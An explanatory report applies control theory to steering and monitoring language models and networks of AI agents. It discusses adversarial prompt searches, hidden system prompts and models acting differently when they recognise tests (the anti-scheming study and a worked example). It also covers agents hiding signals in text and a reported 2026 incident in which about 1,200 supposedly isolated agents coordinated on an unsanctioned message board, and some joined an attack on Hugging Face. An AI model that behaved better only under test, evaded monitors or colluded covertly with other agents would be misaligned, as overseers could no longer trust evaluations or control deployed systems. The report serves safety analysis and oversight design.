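The control theory of prompting dates from 2023. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues analysed which states a chatbot's inputs can bring about, but only for "meaningful sentences", which they defined using text from the internet. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues objected that this leaves out unusual inputs and outputs, which matter when building real systems, so they allowed any sequence of tokens.

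"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports experiments that put a prompt of up to ten tokens before a Wikipedia passage and searched for one that would make a chosen target token the model's next output. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of passage-target pairs if prompts of at most $k$ tokens can produce the target for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the pairs. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. When the target came from anywhere in the vocabulary, the search succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, although prompts of a few tokens were enough to produce some of the least likely targets.

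A successful search proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search may have missed a prompt that works, so these percentages are lower bounds. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can reach in a single self-attention layer (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens). The fixed text shifts the layer's output in certain directions, and if that shift is too large for $k$ prompt tokens to cancel, no prompt of that length can produce the target. The shift that a prompt can cancel has an upper bound proportional to $k$.

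These experiments stop after one token. An operator usually cares about a property of a whole reply, such as its tone, and can try again if the first reply is wrong.

### Dialogue as a control process

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats that situation as a control problem. A dialogue begins with a starting prompt $x_0$. At each turn the user sends an input $u_t$, the model replies, and a readout $h$ turns the reply into a measured value $y$, such as its length or a formality score. The method needs no access to the model's internals. Cheng and colleagues call each reply a state, but in their equations a reply can depend on everything said before it, so the state in this report's sense is the whole transcript.

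The reachable set from $x_0$ after $t$ turns contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, \tilde{y} : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = \tilde{y} \,\}$$

A system is controllable on a set of values $\mathcal{Y}'$ if, for some $t$, the reachable set from every starting prompt is $\mathcal{Y}'$. This condition is much weaker than Kalman's because it concerns the measured value and not the state. For example, if the target is a formality of 0.3, any text with that formality meets it.

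Even so, exact control of a continuous score is impossible. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write at most $V^\tau$ different texts of $\tau$ tokens, so it can produce only finitely many of the infinitely many scores between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept any score within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the target. With $\gamma = 0.1$, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of width 0.1.

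They relax the definition in two more ways, since nobody can try every input or every starting prompt. First, the tester draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution, and a bin counts as reached from a starting prompt only if at least a fraction $p$ of the resulting dialogues end in it. Second, the tester also draws starting prompts from a chosen distribution, and the $\alpha$-controllable set contains the bins reached from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of starting prompts.

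Cheng and colleagues give an example with four starting prompts and sentences of 2, 3, 5 or 8 words, where each length can be reached from exactly three of the prompts. With $\alpha = 0.25$, all four lengths are in the controllable set. But if a different prompt fails for each length, no starting prompt can reach all four. A system that passes this test may therefore still be unable to give an operator the full range of lengths in one conversation.

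### How many dialogues the test needs

The test samples $k$ starting prompts and runs $m$ dialogues from each, with random inputs. It records which bins the dialogues reach from each starting prompt, and keeps the bins that every starting prompt reached. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound for each sample size. With $N$ bins,

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right), \qquad k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

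$\delta_R$ is the allowed chance that the dialogues from one starting prompt miss a bin they should have found. $\epsilon$ limits how much of the final set may be included by mistake, and $\delta_C$ is the allowed chance of exceeding that limit even if every reachable set is correct.

With ten bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta_R = 0.001$, the first bound gives 180 dialogues. If 5% of dialogues reach a bin, the probability that none of the 180 do is $0.95^{180}$, or about 0.0001. With ten bins, the probability of missing any such bin is at most ten times that. With $\alpha$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the second bound gives 57 starting prompts. If fewer than 90% of starting prompts reach a bin, the probability that all 57 do is below $0.9^{57}$, about 0.25%.

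The whole test takes $180 \times 57 = 10{,}260$ dialogues, and its stated joint confidence is

$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.999^{57} \approx 0.90$$

By the same formulas, a joint confidence of 0.95 would take about 12,400 dialogues. The main advantage of the bounds is that they require no assumptions about how the model works. Cheng and colleagues checked the first bound on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution. With $\delta_R = 0.05$, the bound gave a sample size of 104, but about 40 would have been enough.

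The number of bins has little effect on $m$, the number of dialogues required from each starting prompt. At $\delta_R = 0.05$, going from 10 bins to 100 raises $m$ only from 104 to 149. Looking for rarer outputs requires far more dialogues, since $m$ grows roughly as $1/p$. With eight bins and $p = 0.001$, the formula gives 5,073. The paper's example for this case gives 2,204, apparently because base-10 and natural logarithms were confused. With that many dialogues, the chance of missing at least one of the eight bins could be as high as about 61%.

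### What the guarantee leaves open

The test cannot rule out outputs rarer than $p$. An output that appears in one dialogue in 1,000 has an 84% chance of being absent from a sample of 180. One that appears in one dialogue in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from all 10,260 dialogues, yet a service that handles a million such dialogues a day would produce it about ten times daily. That rate would matter if the output were instructions for making a weapon, though it hardly matters for tone.

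The test also does not cover inputs outside the chosen distribution. If the tester samples only polite requests for a story at a given formality, the test will never produce an output that requires an odd string of symbols, however many dialogues the tester runs. Bhargava and colleagues searched for such strings. Sampling therefore helps predict what ordinary use will produce, while searching helps find what a determined user can achieve. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution of inputs or starting prompts, or to a different readout.

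A bin can also be missing from the final set even though it belongs to the $\alpha$-controllable set. These false negatives are possible whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, although Cheng and colleagues state in a footnote that their estimate has none. Suppose that 95% of starting prompts reach a bin and the rest never do. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the bin belongs in the set, but after 57 starting prompts it stays in the final set only if all of them came from the 95%, which has a probability of about 5%.

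The estimate can also include bins that should be left out. The proof of the second bound treats each sampled reachable set as exact, but the first bound guarantees only that no commonly reached bin is missing. Suppose half of the starting prompts reach a bin in 6% of dialogues and the other half in 4%. Only half meet the 5% threshold, so the bin should be left out, but with 180 dialogues per prompt the estimate would still include it about 98% of the time. The figure of 0.90 is reliable only when starting prompts reach each bin either often or not at all.

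The test has a more basic problem when the model picks its tokens at random, because $p$ then reflects both the tester's choice of input and the model's own randomness. A model that ignored every request and wrote at a random level of formality would land in each of the ten bins 10% of the time from any starting prompt. It would pass the test for full controllability even though nobody could steer it. To exclude this case, a tester has to repeat the same input and measure how often the target appears, as in the definition of reaching a target with a stated probability. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by always taking the most likely token, which makes the model deterministic.

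### Formality and model size

In their main experiment with text, Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models for stories at a given formality between 0 and 1, with and without five worked examples in the first request. A second neural network scored each story. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal, which is close to the best feedback possible. Each dialogue had up to five turns, and the starting prompts were conversation openers written by another model.

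| Model | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Not fully controllable | Not fully controllable |
| Qwen3-4B | Not fully controllable | Fully controllable by turn five |
| Gemma3-4B | Not fully controllable | Fully controllable by turn five |

Without examples, all three models tended to write too formally, though the controllable set grew over the five turns. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

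A model is fully controllable here if every bin can be reached by some input, even if the model doesn't deliver what the user asks for. Cheng and colleagues measure how closely the output matches the request separately, as calibration. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a typical error of 0.09. When image generators were asked for images at a given colour saturation, two of them covered the whole range, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. To get a particular saturation from them, a user would need a table of which request produces which result.

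The feedback often failed to bring the score closer to the target. When asked for a formality of 25.65%, Qwen3-4B did well, scoring 12.27% on its first attempt and 25.24% on its second. But when asked for 96.31%, it scored between 99.62% and 99.72% on its first four attempts, despite feedback each time that the text was too formal. Its third and fourth attempts differed from the second by only a word or two, and its fifth repeated the second word for word. This still counts as a success in the test, because the error is well within the tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points). Many of the other dialogues overshot, going from too formal to too informal or the reverse, whereas a linear controller with well-chosen gains would settle on its target.

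When Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were asked for a given level of formality without examples, coverage rose steadily with model size. Calibration improved most between the two smallest models and then levelled off. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a model that picked formality at random. The experiments did not include the much larger models that companies now deploy, though the trend may well continue in them.

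Success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B, the best at formality, covered only 7% of the range when asked for sentences with a given average word length, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B. SmolLM3-3B usually produced an odd or even number as requested, but it was not controllable on that task because it failed from some starting prompts. The intersection over starting prompts is designed to detect such failures, which are hidden in an average score.

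### What visible text reveals

Liu and colleagues asked the corresponding question about observability. If a user sees every token the model produces, the user knows the last token in the window after one step, the last two after two steps, and the whole window after $c$ steps. This is the whole proof, and it holds for any network.

This establishes that the user can know the present state, which Boyacıoğlu and van Breugel call constructability. It does not establish that the user can recover the starting state. If the context window began with 1,000 hidden tokens, they may have left it before the user knows everything in it. The outputs alone do not reveal the starting state unless the user has seen the original text. A model whose whole context is visible is therefore observable almost by definition, since the state is the text and the user can read it.

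The result fails when part of the context is hidden. Liu and colleagues added a hidden one-token system prompt to two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They tried 100 hidden tokens with the same visible question and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical output contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and about 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

They also tried hidden prompts made by averaging the vectors that represent ten random tokens, instead of using words. The largest indistinguishable group then made up about 70% of the cases for GPT-2 and 15% for LLaMA-2-7B. In another version, the model stored part of its last output vector as a hidden memory, and the user knew how the memory started but not how many tokens it kept. The largest group then made up about 80% of the cases for GPT-2 and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B. In all of these setups, the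 provider could change the path of the activations without the user seeing any difference in the text.

The percentages depend on the models and questions, so they are not reliable estimates for current systems, but the reason for the failure is general. These experiments always took the most likely token, which discards differences in probability. If one hidden prompt gives a word a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.7, the visible text contains that word either way.

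With random sampling, a user can detect the difference because the two prompts give the outputs different probabilities, which is enough for observability in a random system. If the user asks the same question in separate conversations and counts how often that word appears, they need about 260 replies to tell 0.6 from 0.7 with an error of 5%, by the normal approximation used for the alarm. A different question might distinguish the prompts in one reply, so how much a user can learn about a hidden prompt depends on what they think to ask.

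### From the transcript to the activations

Anyone with the weights and the full context can run the text through the network again and recover every activation. A user of a closed model cannot do this, even with the same text. Kalman's definition of observability assumes that the observer knows the system's equations, so a proof that visible text determines the activations applies to an auditor who has the weights.

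Even an auditor who can determine a language model's activations does not necessarily understand them. Similarly, a program and its input determine everything in the computer's memory, but a complete copy of that memory does not explain why the program gave its answer. Observability in Kalman's sense means that the numbers describing the system's state can be uniquely determined. That was enough for an aircraft because engineers already knew which number was the pitch and which was the speed, but nobody has labelled a language model's activations in advance.

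One way to label some of them is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and estimates a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true. In control terms, a probe adds a row to $C$. Unlike the rows for the four agents, this row is learned from training examples and may be wrong on inputs that differ from those examples. Mabrok and Zafari also point out that a probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not how the state evolves or what controls it. The network may carry the information without using it for the answer.

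The reverse can also happen, because a model's output can leave out some of what shaped it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has two roles. The model reads it back as it continues, so the text is part of the state and can change the answer. People also use it as a sensor, by reading it as an account of why the model acted. The way the loop works guarantees the first role, but we need evidence to know whether the text is an accurate account. Much of the calculation behind each token takes place inside the network, and Liu and colleagues' proof does not require the model to describe it in words.

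When a model takes some steps without writing a token, the transcript is an even less complete record of its state, because the state now includes the vector passed between steps. Liu and colleagues prove that for some networks that feed back vectors instead of tokens, the output determines neither the starting state nor the current one.

Good predictions do not rule out this kind of drift. In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) constructs a case in which the hidden vector has two parts. The first contains all the information needed to predict the next token as well as possible. The second follows a random walk and has no effect on the output layer. The model's predictions are perfect by the usual measure, but when it runs forward on its own vectors, without text to correct it, the expected squared error in the second part grows in proportion to the number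 of steps.

The second part is an unobservable direction like the gap between the two identical workers, except that it does not fade. Hong's argument is purely mathematical and doesn't show that any trained model behaves this way, but it does mean that low prediction error on visible text is not enough to establish what happens during silent steps. To find that out, whoever runs such a model would have to record the vectors.

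### When the model recognises a test

The methods so far all assume that the rule linking state to output stays the same. Kalman's observability matrix uses one $C$ for every reading, and Cheng and colleagues use one readout throughout. Their formality scorer would give the same text the same score in a test or in real use. But an evaluator usually wants to measure something behind the text, such as a tendency to break rules when nobody is watching. The model's behaviour is then part of the measuring instrument, and it may change if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

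There is evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, trained models to avoid covert rule-breaking and found much less of it afterwards. But the models' reasoning text often indicated that they took the situation for a test, and experiments that changed this awareness showed that it lowered the rate of covert actions. The two organisations could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

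Some invented numbers show how far off the readings can be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30% of tasks that it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.039$$

A second model that breaks the rule 3.9% of the time everywhere would give the same test results. If evaluators record only whether the rule was broken, they can't distinguish the two models however many of these tests they run, although the first breaks the rule nearly eight times as often in real use. As with a biased judge, more tests only make evaluators more confident in the wrong rate. If better-disguised tests cut recognition to 50%, the first model's measured rate rises to 15.5%, about half its true rate.

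The network is the same function in testing and in real use, and the signs of a test are part of the text in its window. But the tests cover only one region of the state space. Some hidden tendencies of a nonlinear system show only under certain inputs, and a recognisable test is an input under which this tendency stays hidden. The sampling bounds do not help, because they cover only the distribution of starting prompts that the tester used. If the model can distinguish that distribution from real use, the guarantee does not extend to real use.

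Evaluators can look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. In the tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the reasoning text served as a sensor for this recognition, and an evaluator who sees a model write that it is probably being tested knows to discount the result. A model that doesn't mention a test may not have noticed it, or may have noticed without writing it down, and the transcript alone may not show which. A probe on the activations might, but training it requires examples where someone already knows whether the model recognised the test.

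## Networks of AI agents

When several language models work together, each has its own context window, and what one writes becomes part of what another reads. The state of the group therefore consists of all the context windows, stored files, unread messages and whatever the agents' tools can change.

### From matrices to messages

The survey *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the usual model, in which nodes are agents and links are their interactions. The rest of the theory translates roughly as follows:

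| Control theory | Group of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Node | An agent with its context window and memory |
| Link from $j$ to $i$ | Any route by which $j$'s output can enter $i$'s context, such as a message, a shared file or a tool that both use |
| Input | An instruction, an edited message, a changed memory file or a refusal to approve an action |
| Sensor | A copy of the messages, a record of tool calls or a score for an agent's work |
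| Link strength | No fixed number |

The last row shows the most serious gap. A reviewer may ignore nine messages from a worker and rewrite everything because of the tenth, so no single coefficient describes the link between them.

Inputs can also change the links between agents, whereas in the linear model $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$, an input adds to the state but never changes $A$. For example, if an operator asks worker 2 to send its drafts to worker 3, the instruction creates a link. Agents can also start other agents, which changes the number of nodes.

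*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, calls the software around each model the harness. The harness turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and may hold some actions until someone approves them. An organisation that runs every agent can put both sensors and inputs in the harnesses.

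Reid and colleagues also list failures that would weaken such sensors. Agents might hide signals in ordinary-looking text, or their messages might drift into a form that people can't read. The log would still contain every word, but the operator would learn less from it.

### Models of debate and correction

In *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Javed (2026) attempts a full theory of agreement among language models. An online listing (2026) marks the paper as withdrawn, and its mathematics has serious errors, but it shows what such a theory has to assume.

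The state $x_i$ of each agent is one number, the log-odds it gives to one answer over another. A positive link means that the receiver moves toward the sender's view, and a negative link (a critique) means that it moves toward the opposite view. If $\sigma_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from $j$ to $i$, the matrix form of the model gives

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j \big(\sigma_{ji}\,x_j - |\sigma_{ji}|\,x_i\big)$$

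Javed also writes the rule agent by agent, but puts the sign on the wrong term, so this version differs from the matrix form for every critique. The matrix form is standard.

A network is structurally balanced if every cycle contains an even number of critiques. Javed's matrix equation pulls each agent toward zero at least as strongly as all its neighbours together can push it away, so no deviation can grow. This contradicts his claim that agents in an unbalanced network diverge or oscillate forever. For three agents that criticise each other in a circle, the eigenvalues are −2 and $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$, so the agents' views oscillate, but the oscillations die out and every agent ends at log-odds of zero, which means complete indecision. The paper's appendix reaches the same result for a loop of two agents.

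Another theorem states that a balanced network will agree on one answer if one faction has more expertise than the other. Two agents that criticise each other form a balanced network. If they start at 3 and 1, so that both favour the same answer, the equation takes them to 1 and −1, which are opposite answers. Expertise doesn't appear in the equation, so they end up disagreeing even if one agent has more expertise.

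Javed reports experiments with five copies of LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One agent answered 78.1% of the problems correctly, and a majority vote of five answered 84.5% correctly. When all five criticised each other, accuracy was zero and the debate never settled. With Javed's repair method, which adjusts the links when a debate gets stuck, accuracy was 92.4%. But the equation predicts that differences among five mutual critics shrink to 5% of their size in one unit of time, so the reported oscillations, if real, are evidence against it. The equation also describes a choice between two options, while the problems have numerical answers. Javed's abstract mentions results for Mistral and Gemma models as well, but the results table covers only LLaMA-3.

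The paper's point about hidden system prompts doesn't depend on the faulty theorems. Such a prompt can give an agent an aim that its messages do not show, so an operator who infers from the messages which agents support each other may get the sign of a link wrong.

### Corrections that arrive late

Many systems include an agent that checks the others' claims, but the check takes time. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* models this as a network that contains correctors and shows that corrections can cause oscillation if they are too strong or too late. The simplest case has one agent that keeps all of its deviation and a verifier that removes a share $k$ of the deviation it saw $d$ steps ago:

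$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

The deviation dies out only if $k$ is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one step, and below about 0.618 with a delay of two steps. The last figure is the inverse of the golden ratio and matches the paper's threshold.

Suppose the delay is two steps, $k$ is 0.8 and the deviation has been 1 for three steps. The deviation then falls to −1.56 and rises to 2.15. A verifier with $k = 0.5$ would also overshoot, but each swing would be smaller than the last. Asking a slow verifier to be stricter can therefore make a group less reliable.

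A single reading can also mislead. An operator who stopped the process at the reading of 0.04 would conclude that the agent was on task. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) makes the same point about debates, which often end after a fixed number of rounds. Agents that agree in one round may disagree in the next, so one round of agreement does not show that they have settled. An operator has to watch for longer or know something about how the agents revise their answers.

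The delayed-verification model also includes a rule for placing a limited number of correctors. The placement score has diminishing returns, so greedy selection achieves at least about 63% of the best possible score. This guarantee applies only within the model, which still requires fixed link strengths.

### Language models as slow supervisors

Control engineers have been more cautious. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September 2026 survey by Du and Chan, keeps the language model out of the fast feedback loop. An ordinary controller acts every few milliseconds, and the language model changes the controller's settings every few seconds or minutes. In a network of agents, those settings may include the link strengths.

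This lets Du and Chan reuse existing theory. The time the model takes to answer acts as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and the limited choice of tokens as rounding. They treat a false but plausible answer as a disturbance $\delta$ and assume that large errors are rare:

$$\Pr(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

Here, for each error size $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ gives the largest allowed probability of an error above that size. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the assumption holds, the state should stay within a range that depends on the size of the errors. Suppose an agent keeps a share $m$ of its deviation at each step, and the supervisor adds an error of at most 0.1. The deviation eventually stays below $0.1/(1-m)$, which is 0.2 for $m = 0.5$ and 1 for $m = 0.9$. If $m = 1$, the deviation can grow without limit.

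Du and Chan call their argument "a design template, not a theorem", and they ran no experiments. The argument depends on the bound $\beta$, which cannot be determined from a language model's design. It also requires a measure of distance between the model's answer and the ideal one. That distance is clear for a temperature setting, but much less clear for a plan that one agent sends to another. Du and Chan say that systems of several language models coordinating through text have some of the weakest guarantees.

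In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) gave each feedback loop in a dairy barn's ventilation system its own agent, running Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested the agents together in a four-day scenario. Each agent was responsible for one measured quantity. In one version, fixed rules decided which agent took priority when two of them conflicted. These rules guarantee that every conflict has a definite resolution, whatever the language models write, but they don't guarantee that the agents make good decisions.

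### Agents that may send anything

Another line of work drops the assumption that errors are small. A component is called Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including by sending false messages on purpose. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) studies agents that answer the same question and exchange answers over fixed two-way links. Each agent filters out messages it judges unreliable, then revises its answer. The guarantees for honest agents require the network to be $(F+1)$-robust, where $F$ bounds the number of Byzantine agents.

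By the standard definition, a network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside it. The four-agent network in the running example would not be 2-robust if all its links ran both ways. If the planner and worker 2 form one group and worker 3 and the reviewer form the other, every agent has only one neighbour outside its group. Adding a two-way link between the workers would make the network 2-robust.

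This condition ensures that honest agents hear from enough others, which is different from being able to steer them. It also relies on each agent being able to recognise bad messages. In sensor networks the filter can discard extreme numbers, but a false argument in fluent prose may not look extreme. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) examines the same classical theory for one-way links and includes experiments on language-model agents.

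### Information lost between agents

A chain of agents can lose information even if none of them is faulty. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models a group of agents as a network without cycles, in which each agent acts on the messages it receives and any evidence of its own. The paper proves that no such group can do better, on average, than one ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence, because messages between agents can preserve or lose evidence but cannot create it.

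They also measure what a chain loses. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $M_0$ the original evidence and $M_\ell$ the message after hand-off $\ell$. If the final agent reports probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, the expected loss from $L$ hand-offs is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} I(Y;\, M_{\ell-1} \mid M_\ell)$$

Each term is the information about the answer that the earlier message contains and the later one lacks. No term is negative, so later agents cannot recover information lost in an earlier hand-off unless they get evidence from elsewhere. In the chain of ten nodes, by contrast, the signal weakened at every link, but an observer with a perfect sensor could still recover it.

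Passing on a worker's answer without its confidence can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a worker's confidence in its answer is 90% in half of all cases and 60% in the rest. A wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and a human check a loss of 3. If the reviewer receives the confidence along with the answer, it accepts the 90% answers at an expected loss of 1 and sends the others for checking, for an average loss of 2. If it receives only the answer, it can assume no more than 75% confidence each time. Its best policy is then to accept everything, which raises the average loss to 2.5.

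Ao and colleagues tested relays of different lengths on 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Only the first agent saw the question.

| Agents in the chain | Correct, GPT-4.1 mini | Correct, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 41.2% | Not tested |
| 3 | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 22.5% | Not tested |

With five agents, the chain did slightly worse than guessing. But the test was unusually harsh. In the three-agent chain, the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it, and the final agent had to choose a letter without seeing the options. Much of the drop may reflect what the first agent was told to leave out. Most real systems would let later agents see the original request.

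In another test, the first agent sent its probability for each option instead of a written analysis. On 50 questions, a chain of three agents was right 75.2% of the time with probabilities, compared with 58.1% with prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, but the content changed too, since the probabilities amount to an answer, which the prose was supposed to avoid giving.

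New evidence helped only when the model did not already know the information. Access to a database raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7% on questions about invented entities. On the ordinary questions, a single agent scored 87.2% with Wikipedia, slightly below its 90.7% without it.

The theorem implies that adding more reviewers at the end of the chain cannot recover a lost detail. A second opinion on the same evidence can still be useful, because the theorem's benchmark is an ideal reasoner and a real model can miss things on a first reading. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that more computation on the same evidence can improve results. Sending the original request directly to the reviewer is a better remedy for lost details, and in control terms it adds one link to the network.

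### Faulty agents and committed minorities

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of arranging a small group of agents. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next. In a flat group, the agents talk as equals. In a hierarchy, one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. The researchers made agents faulty either by rewriting their instructions or by inserting errors into their messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchy, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two.

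This suggests that how the agents are connected matters, but it does not identify driver nodes. Huang and colleagues measured how much damage certain errors did, and an agent that can ruin the group's work may still be unable to steer it to a chosen result. Inserting errors into messages is also an intervention on links, which the node-based theory doesn't describe.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) came closer to testing control in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they did not, and each remembered only its own recent rounds. Populations of 24 to 200 agents, built from three Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on a shared name with no central direction. The researchers then added committed agents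 that always used a different name. With enough of them, the rest of the population switched. The number needed depended on the model and on the name already in use.

The term "driver nodes" fits the committed agents poorly. They supply one constant signal, and the experiment shows only that they can move the population to one new convention. Full control would mean being able to move it to any arrangement of names, including one in which each agent uses a different name. The pairs also form at random, so there is no fixed network on which to run a matching.

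The threshold has no counterpart in the linear theory. If agents averaged their neighbours' opinions, one committed agent would eventually bring a connected population to its own view, and a larger committed group would only do so faster. In the naming experiments, a committed group below the critical size usually fails. The reachable-set definition for random systems describes this better, because it lets an operator ask how likely a committed group of a given size is to bring most of the population to the new name by a given round.

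When agents influence each other, their agreement is also weaker evidence, much as agreement between graders is when they share a fault. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* compares agents' answers after communication to those of a matched group that doesn't communicate. The comparison helps an operator judge how much evidence a given share of votes provides.

### Copies of one model

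Copies of one model with the same instructions are probably often an exception to the structural results because they are symmetric, like the two identical workers. This is an inference from the linear theory, not an experimental finding.

If two copies of a model have the same text in their context windows and always choose the most likely token, they write the same reply. A planner that sends them the same messages can therefore never make them differ. Random sampling will make their replies differ, but the operator doesn't choose how.

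Language also lets the operator avoid this problem in ways the linear model does not allow. Suppose one worker's report is too long and the other's is too short. In the linear model, a shared input moves both workers in the same direction. But if the planner asks both for 500 words, the first can shorten its report and the second can lengthen its own, because each responds to the instruction according to its own state. If the workers have different names in their prompts, a single message can also give each a separate task. The exception is therefore probably narrower for language models than for the identical workers in the example, and a few words of difference may be enough to avoid it.

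Shared weaknesses are harder to remove by changing the prompt. *Multi-LLM Debate* proves that when models have similar abilities or give similar responses, a debate can converge to the majority opinion. If most of the copies start with the same mistake, further rounds may only lead the rest to adopt it.

### A link missing from the diagram

An operator who works from an incomplete diagram can also miscount the drivers needed. The four agents without memory need two drivers. Suppose worker 2 also sends drafts to worker 3, but nobody has recorded this. The links from the planner to worker 2, from worker 2 to worker 3 and from worker 3 to the reviewer then form a matching of size three, so one driver, at the planner, is enough.

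The missing link makes the group easier to steer than the operator believes. This helps the operator if no one else is giving instructions. But an attacker needs access to only one agent to take over the group, and an operator who relied on the old count would have guarded against an attack on two.

It also misleads the operator about who caused a problem. Suppose that the operator has sensors on worker 3 and the reviewer, all links have strength 0.5, and worker 2 starts with a deviation of 1 while the others start at zero. With no inputs, the readings are:

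| Step | Worker 3 | Reviewer | Reviewer's reading predicted from the old diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

According to the old diagram, worker 3 receives messages only from the planner, so its reading of 0.5 at step 1 seems to show that the planner started with a deviation of 1. The operator correctly infers that worker 2 started at 1, but wrongly infers the same about the planner, which was on task throughout. The observability test doesn't reveal this error, since the old diagram passes it with these two sensors. The test establishes only that the readings determine the state if the model is right.

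The reading at step 2 is half of what the old diagram predicts, which is a warning sign. A careful operator would check such differences before acting on an estimate. This check is harder with real agents, because an operator who expects random variation may attribute the difference to noise. Averaging over repeated runs would help, since it reduces the noise without removing the effect of a missing link.

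### The message board of July 2026

Something similar happened on a large scale in 2026. OpenAI meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another during training and testing. It sometimes cut off their internet access but let them install software packages from an internally hosted service, where agents began leaving messages for each other. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

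The diagram of intended communication showed no links between these agents, but the shared package service connected them because one agent could write to it and another could read what the first had written. To find this connection, an operator would have had to list every place that more than one agent could reach, and check which agents could write there and which could read.

The missing links would also have invalidated any forecast based on testing agents one at a time. In a hypothetical case where an isolated agent joins an attack in 1% of runs, about 12 of 1,200 independent agents would join, and more than 30 would be extremely unlikely. Once the agents can recruit one another, the 1% figure no longer limits how many will act together.

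The usual driver count would not have revealed the danger either, even with the board on the diagram. If the board is a hub with two-way links to 1,200 agents without memory, the network has 1,201 nodes and needs 1,199 drivers, which makes it look almost impossible to control. But that is the number needed to steer every agent separately. A joint attack needs many agents to move toward the same goal, and one message that they all read may be enough for that. The hub is also a poor model of the board because it passes on only one signal at a time, while the board could store many messages at once and let different agents pick up different tasks.

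Such a board is a valuable sensor once investigators know about it, because one log shows messages between hundreds of agents. But this incident involved several communication channels, and a complete log of one would not have covered the others.

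## Several stakeholders with separate information, powers and aims

The tests for observability and controllability assume one operator with access to all the sensors and inputs. But one company may run the planner, another the workers and a third the reviewer, while a regulator has powers over all three but sees none of their logs. Each stakeholder therefore needs a separate analysis of what it can observe and control.

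### Observable to whom

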